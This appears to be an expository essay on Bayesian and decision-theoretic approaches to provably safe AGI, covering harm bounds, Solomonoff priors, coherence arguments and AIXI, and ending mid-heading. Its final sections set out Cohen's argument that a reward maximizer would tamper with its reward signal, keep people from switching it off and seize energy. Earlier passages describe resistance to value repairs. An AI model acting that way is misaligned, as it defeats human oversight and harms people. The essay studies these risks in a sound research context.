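# Bayesian and Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence

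## What would a proof of safety for a general AI system say?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. Developers mostly judge the safety of AI systems by testing them. For AGI, some researchers want the stronger assurance of a mathematical proof, from stated assumptions, that the system will respect human values or at least avoid catastrophe. Most of their proposals build on Bayesian inference, a theory of how to weigh hypotheses against evidence, and decision theory, which covers how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

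Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an early statement of the aim in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence when a mistake could be catastrophic. In one of their examples, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. They ask for an exact account of the problem the system should solve and a reason to expect this particular system to solve it. They compare the task with computer chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play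 as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named a second programme in the slides of a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017). His fuller essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describes a simple case in which a person can expect to do better with the machine than without it, whatever that person's preferences. The proof holds "under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". Later, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked whether enough computing power could help us design a provably safe AGI.

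### The form of a safety theorem

A safety theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this bad event has at most this probability". It is about a mathematical model of the system, so someone still has to show by other means that the actual system resembles the model.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, within a broader scheme that combines a world model, a specification of harm and a verifier. They treat harm as a yes-or-no variable, and assume that one hypothesis on a list is true and that the system gave it some probability at the start. Their strongest result is that, with high probability, the true chance of harm from an action never exceeds a ceiling that the system could in principle calculate. This result involves two probabilities that are easily confused: the chance that the action does harm,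 and the chance that the observations were so misleading that the ceiling is too low.

A proof of the same form can cover training instead of action. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the bad event as training that produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of harm past a set limit even behind a guardrail (a check that blocks risky outputs). They prove that this event is improbable, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such predictors are. The theorem does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It also measures harm by the ideal estimate from the available data, which may differ from the truth, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

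### Beliefs, utilities and choices

Most of these theorems share a vocabulary, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) set out in a very general form in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. An agent alternates between acting and observing, and its *history* is the record of its actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives, after any history, the agent's next action or the probability of each possible action. A *world model* gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. (Leike and colleagues call it an environment; the 2024 paper on harm calls it a theory.) *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Researchers call it *reward* when it is divided into amounts received at each step.

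An agent that does not know which world model is true can spread its belief over several. The *prior* is the weight it gives each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which yields the *posterior*:

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Σₖ P(k) × P(D | k)

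Here h is a hypothesis, D is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis k on the list. The expected-utility rule then takes over. For each action a, the agent averages the utility U(a, h) over the hypotheses, using the posterior weights, and it picks the action with the highest average:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | D) × U(a, h)

Suppose an AI assistant must decide what to do with a folder of old files. It assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to "the user wants the files archived" and 0.5 to "the user wants them deleted". It then finds that the user has labelled the folder "records". Suppose a user who wants archiving would write that label with probability 0.4, and a user who wants deletion with probability 0.1. To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for archiving and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for deletion. Dividing each by their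 sum, 0.25, gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2.

The designer has supplied the utilities in the middle columns below, with a heavy penalty for deleting files that the user wanted to keep.

| Action | User wants archiving | User wants deletion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 10 | −1 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8 |
| Delete | −100 | 10 | 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 10 = −78 |

The assistant archives the files. It would do so even if the label had favored deletion four to one, since archiving would score 1.2 and deletion −12. With these numbers, deletion scores higher only when its posterior probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Starting from equal priors, that requires evidence more than ten times as likely under deletion as under archiving.

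The calculation depends on considering both hypotheses. Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, illustrates this with a robot facing two doors and two equally likely theories that fit everything it has seen. In one theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. In the other, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing much. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a 25% chance of causing deaths, because half the time it picks the theory with cake behind the left door, and half of those times that theory is false. A robot that considers both theories chooses the right-hand door, which kills no one under either theory.

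All of this assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true world model is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior weight. If the user wanted the files sent to an accountant before anything else was done with them, neither hypothesis is true, and the true one has a prior weight of zero because it isn't on the list. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no amount of evidence can raise it above zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), an exposition of the Bayesian framework, assumes realizability at the outset, and the 2024 harm bounds also depend on it.

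### The Solomonoff prior

One way to make realizability plausible is to use an enormous list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every world model that a computer program can express. Each program receives the weight 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets about one part in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one part in a million. The prior probability of a string of observations x is the sum of the weights of the programs whose output begins with x:

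M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−length of p)

The sum includes only minimal programs, so a program is not counted again with useless bits added to the end. Each program's weight is the chance of generating it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. M(x) is roughly the chance that a general-purpose computer's output starts with x when it runs a program generated this way.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea with a run of zeros. Two short lines of Python can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter, so it is longer. After ten zeros both programs fit the data, but the shorter one carries more weight, so the prediction favours another zero. With this prior, realizability requires only that a program could compute the true probabilities. If so, the predictions converge rapidly to those probabilities, a result of Solomonoff's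 that *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes as central. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, uses the same prior to maximize expected reward.

No machine can use the Solomonoff prior, because it cannot be computed. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever print a given string. The weights also depend on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the program that switches to ones is the shorter of the two. The usual replies are that the differences between languages disappear with enough data and that computable approximations exist. Neth objects that these replies do not combine, since the computable approximations do not always converge with one another. A theorem about the exact prior therefore does not automatically apply to a system that only approximates it.

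### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee *in the limit* describes what happens as the agent's experience grows without bound. Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world model at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero, provided that the true world model is in the class. They don't give a rate of convergence, and think that one is probably impossible for classes this large. The agent could therefore do harm for any length of time before the gap becomes small.

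Another problem with the definition is that it measures the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent that has already done irreparable damage therefore only has to match the best policy still available to it. If every remaining policy is equally bad, the agent meets that standard perfectly.

Other theorems hold *with high probability at all times*, from the first step. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never drops below δ times its prior weight. If the assistant's true hypothesis starts at 1/2 and δ is 1/20, then with probability at least 95% its weight never falls below 1/40. A system could then block any action that looks too dangerous under any hypothesis with at least that weight, and with the same probability the true hypothesis would always be among those it checks.

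The problem is that the floor can be very low. If the true world model takes a 20-bit program, which is shorter than three characters of ordinary text, and the prior gives it a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the same δ puts the floor near one part in 21 million. Many false and alarming hypotheses may lie above a floor that low, and a system that heeds them all may do nothing useful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems. The designer also doesn't know the true hypothesis's prior weight, so choosing a safe floor requires a further assumption.

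*Regret* is how much value an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark policy, often the best policy given the true world model. A typical theorem bounds the total loss over T steps by something that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Unlike a result that holds only in the limit, such a bound counts the losses made while learning, but it doesn't restrict how they are distributed across steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the bound is the square root of T, a million steps allow a total loss of 1,000, which could be a loss of 0.001 at every step or complete failure at a thousand steps.

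Regret bounds also tend to require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, where one gives full reward forever, the other gives none, and nothing indicates which is which. For any policy, at least one arrangement of the buttons makes the expected loss at least half of all future reward, and that loss grows in proportion to T. Leike and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can recover from its errors, and they call the assumption unavoidable for their regret bound. The assumption is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes, because it rules out errors that can't be undone.

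### What people value and what the world is like

Proofs of this sort need two things that nobody yet knows how to provide for a general system. The first is a correct statement of what people value. In the file example, the assistant was cautious only because the designer typed in −100. Had the designer typed −1, an assistant with four-to-one evidence for deletion would have followed both rules correctly and deleted the files, and one time in five the user would have lost something they wanted. Russell's essay argues more generally that a machine's decisions may look absurd to an ordinary person if its utility function is wrong, however accurate its model of the world.

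A more intelligent system would not obviously be more likely to do what its designers meant. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Such a system might act this way even if it fully understood what its designers meant. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people using contraceptives even though they know that sex evolved for reproduction.

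The other ingredient is an accurate model of the world, or at least a prior that gives the truth enough weight for the system to learn it from evidence. Russell's programme links the two ingredients. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he has the machine treat the person's preferences as another unknown, with a prior that it updates as it watches what the person does. The designer no longer has to write the preferences down, but the machine's hypotheses must include the true ones. Soares and Fallenstein had already raised the concern that an agent that learns values this way could still have an incentive to resist repairs to its value-learning framework, even when that framework is wrong.

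## Why Bayesian inference and expected utility?

Bayes' rule and the expected-utility rule are not the only ways to handle uncertainty, so starting a theory of safe AGI from them needs some justification. Most of that justification comes from twentieth-century results about betting, preference and statistics. Philosophers and economists mostly treat the two rules as a standard that a rational agent ought to meet. Some AI researchers treat them as a prediction, arguing that an advanced system that reasoned in any other way would waste its resources. Someone who wants to prove a theorem about a machine can adopt the rules as a convenient language without making either claim.

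### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a degree of belief is treated as a betting price. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker can then sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the two probabilities were 0.4 each, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains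 that a bookmaker can exploit any violation of the probability axioms in a similar way. A converse theorem shows that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.

The argument extends to conditional probability, and so to Bayes' rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a numerical example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the explanatory site Arbital. In a weather version of it, an agent prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents and a ticket on "the match is cancelled, given rain" at 70 cents, with the second ticket refunded if it stays dry. The agent should then price a ticket on "rain and a cancelled match" at 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents, but it asks only 20. A bookmaker sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third from it.

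| Outcome | Rain tickets | Conditional tickets | "Rain and cancelled" tickets | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −$6 | $0 (refunded) | +$2 | −$4 |
| Rain, match played | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

By a related argument, an agent that plans to revise its beliefs using any rule other than Bayes' rule can be offered bets it will accept, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that together guarantee it a loss.

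How much the Dutch book argument proves is debatable. The agent can decline to bet, or might never meet a clever bookmaker. A foolish bookmaker could even take the other side of the same bets and give the agent a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The axioms also require certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out yet. This is a more serious problem for machines with limited computing power, because a confidence of 0.5 in such a truth may be sensible. Ramsey and de Finetti themselves saw violating the axioms as a kind of inconsistency, and that interpretation seems easier to defend than the warning about lost money.

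### From preferences to utilities

Dutch books constrain beliefs only. For choices, the central result is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it places four conditions on an agent's preferences among them:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
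- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and any Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

By the theorem, preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how u can be measured. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, but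 the preferences determine the rest. Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 3/4, and setting them at 1 and 5 puts Bangkok at 4, which describes the same preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. His agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This requirement is very demanding, because the agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as an act that produces "a wet stroll in the rain" in a state where it is dry. The theorem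 also does not show that the derived probabilities are what the agent actually believes, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.

Abraham Wald came to the subject from statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered rules for acting on observations and compared their expected losses in each possible state of the world. He proved, under what he called weak conditions, that for any such rule there is a Bayesian one, optimal for some prior, that does at least as well in every state. The assistant with the folder of old files from the previous section can illustrate this. A user who wants the files archived labels the folder "records" with probability 0.4, and one who wants them deleted does so with probability 0.1. Using the same utilities as before, two policies compare as follows:

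| Policy | Average utility if the user wants archiving | Average utility if the user wants deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete labelled folders, archive the rest | −34 | 0.10 |
| Archive labelled folders, delete one in eight of the rest | 1.75 | 0.24 |

The top policy responds to the evidence in the wrong direction, and the other policy does better whatever the user wants. The better policy is also optimal for an agent whose prior probability of "deletion" is 20/23, or about 87%. With that prior, archiving and deleting are equally good in expectation when the label is missing, so deleting one folder in eight does no worse than archiving them all.

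Wald's better-known complete class theorems go further and show that every rule that no other rule beats in this way is Bayesian for some prior. They require strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, according to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021). Of all these results, Wald's come closest to showing that an agent must be Bayesian or else do worse than it could. But Wald assumes that the agent can already assign a numerical loss to each outcome.

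### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, which violates transitivity.

1. It pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple.
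2. It accepts a free swap of pineapple for onion.
3. It accepts a free swap of onion for mushroom.

It now has the slice it started with and one cent less, and the cycle can begin again.

An agent that violates independence can be money-pumped too. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where heads pays nothing. Suppose an agent with these preferences gets to play only if the coin lands tails, and a switch, initially set to the $1 million, determines which gamble it plays. Before the flip, the agent pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, it pays another cent to move it back. It would have saved money by leaving the switch alone, however the coin landed. An agent that looked ahead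 could see this and keep its first cent, so the pump also relies on the agent making each decision without considering later ones.

### Will advanced AI maximize expected utility?

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a forecast on arguments of this kind. He argued that an AI system that avoids such vulnerabilities must have preferences that a utility function can represent and must choose by maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky's version is more guarded. He writes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that a machine much more capable than people would look coherent to them because they could not catch its choices going in circles. He also describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments rather than mathematical proofs.

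Elliott Thornley thinks the forecast rests on a mistake. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results that people cite and found none showing that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems contain no claims about losses. Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences, and Wald's theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

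Completeness matters most here, because an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that without completeness, a set of expected-utility functions may be needed instead of one.

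There is a money pump for this case as well. An agent holding the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule it keeps the album, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar, which it prefers to the egg alone. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Thornley adds that the best existing money pumps for the other axioms, those of the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't work against such an agent either.

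One commenter on the essay offered a small theorem. If an agent can name a price for every switch between two states of the world, and no cycle of switches extracts money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. The commenter noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent must maximize expected utility. By the end of the exchange, they agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had only left an assumption unstated.

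John Wentworth and David Lorell replied more directly in *Why Not Subagents?*. In it, Wentworth withdrew his earlier defence of incomplete preferences and argued that they do lead to dominated strategies. Thornley answered that this follows only for a short-sighted agent, which judges each trade against what it currently holds. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* then supplied theorems supporting Thornley's answer, and *Let’s look for coherence theorems* made the disputed claim precise and proved it false in general.

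So the general claim is mathematically false, but there is still reason to doubt how useful preferential gaps are. Once an agent that follows Thornley's rule has given up the egg and the dollar, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. One critic of Petersen's proposal objects that it merely moves this narrowing of preferences to the first step. This matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that accept shutdown.

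Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the forecast, but for different reasons. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to predict behaviour, and argues instead that the case for continuity fails. Consider an agent that will not accept any chance of a certain catastrophe in return for an ordinary benefit. It will pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of the catastrophe, and the same cent to remove a risk of one in a billion. Each payment reduces its risk, so it has no guaranteed loss. Some philosophers formalize the precautionary principle by giving up continuity. A safety engineer might well want an agent like that, although taken literally the attitude would stop a person from crossing the street to pick up a $10 bill, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

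Bales also doubts that competition will remove every vulnerability. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Satisfying the axioms takes computation that a system could use for something else, and it does not protect against ordinary fraud. Bales concludes, more modestly, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximization, though perhaps not very far.

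Even a correct forecast that an AI will maximize expected utility would not, by itself, tell us much about what it will do. An agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot back for an apple is still maximizing utility if it values a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Without limits on the utility function, any behaviour counts as maximizing something. Predicting what an AI will do therefore requires an argument about what it is likely to want, which the axioms do not supply.

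These objections matter little to anyone who uses the two rules as a language for proofs. If a designer builds an agent to follow Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility, a theorem about such agents applies to it whether or not other capable agents would reason the same way. The theorem doesn't cover systems built differently, including those whose developers trained them without choosing their preferences.

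### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

Bengio gives a separate argument for the Bayesian half of the theory, one that doesn't depend on losing money. Machine learning tends to settle on one explanation that fits the data well, although many others may fit equally well. Nothing in the usual training objective rewards keeping the alternatives. The system can then be confidently wrong about a situation where the explanations disagree. More data of the same kind may not help, because even unlimited passive observation can leave several accounts of cause and effect that fit the data.

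Suppose a chemical plant's records show that an open vent and low tank pressure always go together. The open vent may lower the pressure, or a controller may open the vent when the pressure is already low. Both explanations fit the records, but under the first, closing the vent might burst the tank. A system that uses only the second explanation puts that risk at zero. If a system keeps both, gives the first a probability of 0.4, and estimates that under it closing the vent bursts the tank half the time, it puts the risk at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

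Bengio would have the system reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, which works as long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones. This rule is stricter than maximizing expected utility, which would accept the 20% risk for a large enough benefit. The argument therefore supports keeping many hypotheses but not maximizing expected utility, and it would work about as well for an agent that used a set of probability functions instead of one.

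In practice a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and some of its errors would be more serious than others. Treating a false hypothesis as plausible may make the system needlessly cautious, but overlooking a true one removes the protection that the approach was meant to provide. Such omissions are also hard to find, because sampling from the network will almost never produce a hypothesis to which it assigns negligible probability. Bengio suggests several remedies, including searching more widely than the network's estimates recommend and making sure that it covers every theory in the human scientific literature. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea in its plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals.

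### What coherence leaves open

None of these arguments determines which prior to start from. Dutch book arguments rule out probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, but 50–50 and 99–1 are equally acceptable. Wald's theorem supports a different policy for each prior and gives no way to choose between them. Savage's theorem derives a unique probability function, but only from preferences the agent already has, and those preferences will reflect any strange beliefs the agent holds.

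The utility function is just as open. As Yudkowsky says of his pizza example, the argument rules out circular preferences but cannot show that pineapple is better than mushroom. It also cannot show that an agent should care about people, since an agent that assigns high utility to human suffering can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

A bad prior can cause harm even when the utilities are sensible. Suppose the file assistant has its original penalty of −100 for deleting files that the user wanted to keep, but starts out 99% sure that the user wants them deleted. After it sees the label "records", it is still about 96% sure, which is above the 91% threshold, so it deletes the files. It does this even though its beliefs are coherent, it has updated them correctly, and no bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

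## What goes wrong when an ideal Bayesian agent maximizes reward?

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. No computer could run AIXI, but it precisely defines a very intelligent agent, so researchers can prove things about it that they could only guess about future AI systems. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats "universal AI", the theory that grew out of AIXI, as the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence. Much of what researchers have proved about agents like AIXI is discouraging.

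### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It follows the policy π that maximizes

Σₘ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m)

The sum runs over every computable world model m. K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program for m, so 2^(−K(m)) is the model's weight under the Solomonoff prior. V(π, m) is the expected value, if m is true and the agent follows π, of

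γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. The γs are discount weights that sum to one, so rewards in the distant future count for little. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule replaces the prior weights with posterior ones. A policy can react to what the agent observes, so the formula also includes the value of information. An action that yields no reward now may still score well if it reveals which world model is true.

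### Optimal by its own prior

By definition, no policy has a higher average value than AIXI's when worlds are weighted by AIXI's own prior. Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because AIXI can still do worse than another agent in a particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better on Earth, and that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI.

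Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. If a rival policy would act differently at some point, then some computable world gives a reward of 1 forever after the original policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse in that world.

The other kind of optimality depends entirely on the prior. Leike and Hutter demonstrated this with a *dogmatic prior*, which adds a world model to AIXI's ordinary mixture of world models. For any chosen computable policy, however poor, the added model matches the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The added model gets about 91% of the weight and the ordinary mixture gets the other 9%. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, because the added model gives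 no reward and the ordinary mixture can offer at most 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict bits and follows a policy that gets a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half right.

An agent that obeys the threat never gets evidence against it, because the threat and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations for that agent. Realizability doesn't help either, since the dogmatic prior still gives every computable world model some weight. By contrast, changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of errors for a Solomonoff predictor of a computable sequence, because a predictor finds out whether it was right whatever it predicted, while an agent learns only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind their bad priors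 as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### The price of trying everything

The obvious way to correct for a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inq that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. If Inq plans only a bounded distance ahead, its performance in every computable environment approaches the best still achievable from its current situation, a property called strong asymptotic optimality.

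A year later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with such a guarantee must keep repeating every computable course of action, without end, in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action, such as jumping off a roof. Some computable world is identical to the real one up to that point, but there the next jump brings maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same evidence in that world, so it would give up jumping there too and fall short of the best policy forever, which contradicts the guarantee.

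If one of those actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 100 tries is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is below 0.005%. With probability 1, either the agent eventually destroys itself or the opportunity to do so disappears for good. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that acts freely in the real world nearly always has some way of destroying itself. The theorem assumes there is no way to keep getting near-maximal reward forever in the real world. A slightly weaker version applies to Thompson sampling, the method from the first section.

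As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test the idea, and it bothered him that he could never settle it.

AIXI can make the same choice, because it has no such guarantee to meet. In an example from the paper, one button always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or, with prior probability 1/2, never pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops. Stopping looks sensible, but a lack of exploration also keeps a dogmatic prior from being corrected. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring,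 a proposal that a later section examines.

### The box and the camera

Maximizing reward causes problems even when the agent has a sensible prior and runs no fatal experiments, as Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in their 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

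In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box ensures that designers measure the right thing, but the agent's history still fits two world models equally well. In one, reward is the number on the box, and in the other, it is the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so past data cannot distinguish the models.

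Cohen's conclusion rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. An agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games has to do this to score well.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and so recognizes the value of information. Cohen expects this by default, but has designed an agent that violates it.
3. Its prior doesn't heavily favor the box over the camera. A chess program might fail this condition, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores the games. An agent that works in the world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.
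4. Testing the difference costs little. The agent could put a card with another number on it between the box and the camera.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

Testing the camera hypothesis can increase the agent's expected reward even if the agent thinks the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent can keep the box at 0.6 by honest work and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. A test takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can then show the camera a card that reads 1 at every step. Otherwise, it returns to honest work. Its expected reward per step after the test is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604. Without discounting, the test increases total expected reward over any period longer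 than 151 steps, including the test step.

The test refutes the box hypothesis, because the reward matches the card. The agent then works to control what the camera sees. This is *reward tampering*: gaining reward by interfering with the process that supplies it instead of doing the intended task. Using only a card would be a poor plan, since people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent gets more reward by making sure that nobody can interfere. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the agent can always reduce the remaining risk by spending more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. It would therefore compete with people for all usable energy.

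Power is an *instrumental goal* here, meaning the agent wants it only as a means to something else. Steve Omohundro argued that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, and reward maximization is an especially clear case. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add that universal agents would also seek power out of curiosity. They use a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence its future. Their equations show that an approximation to this measure becomes exact as the agent learns, but not that the agent acts to increase empowerment.

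### Would a trained system want reward?

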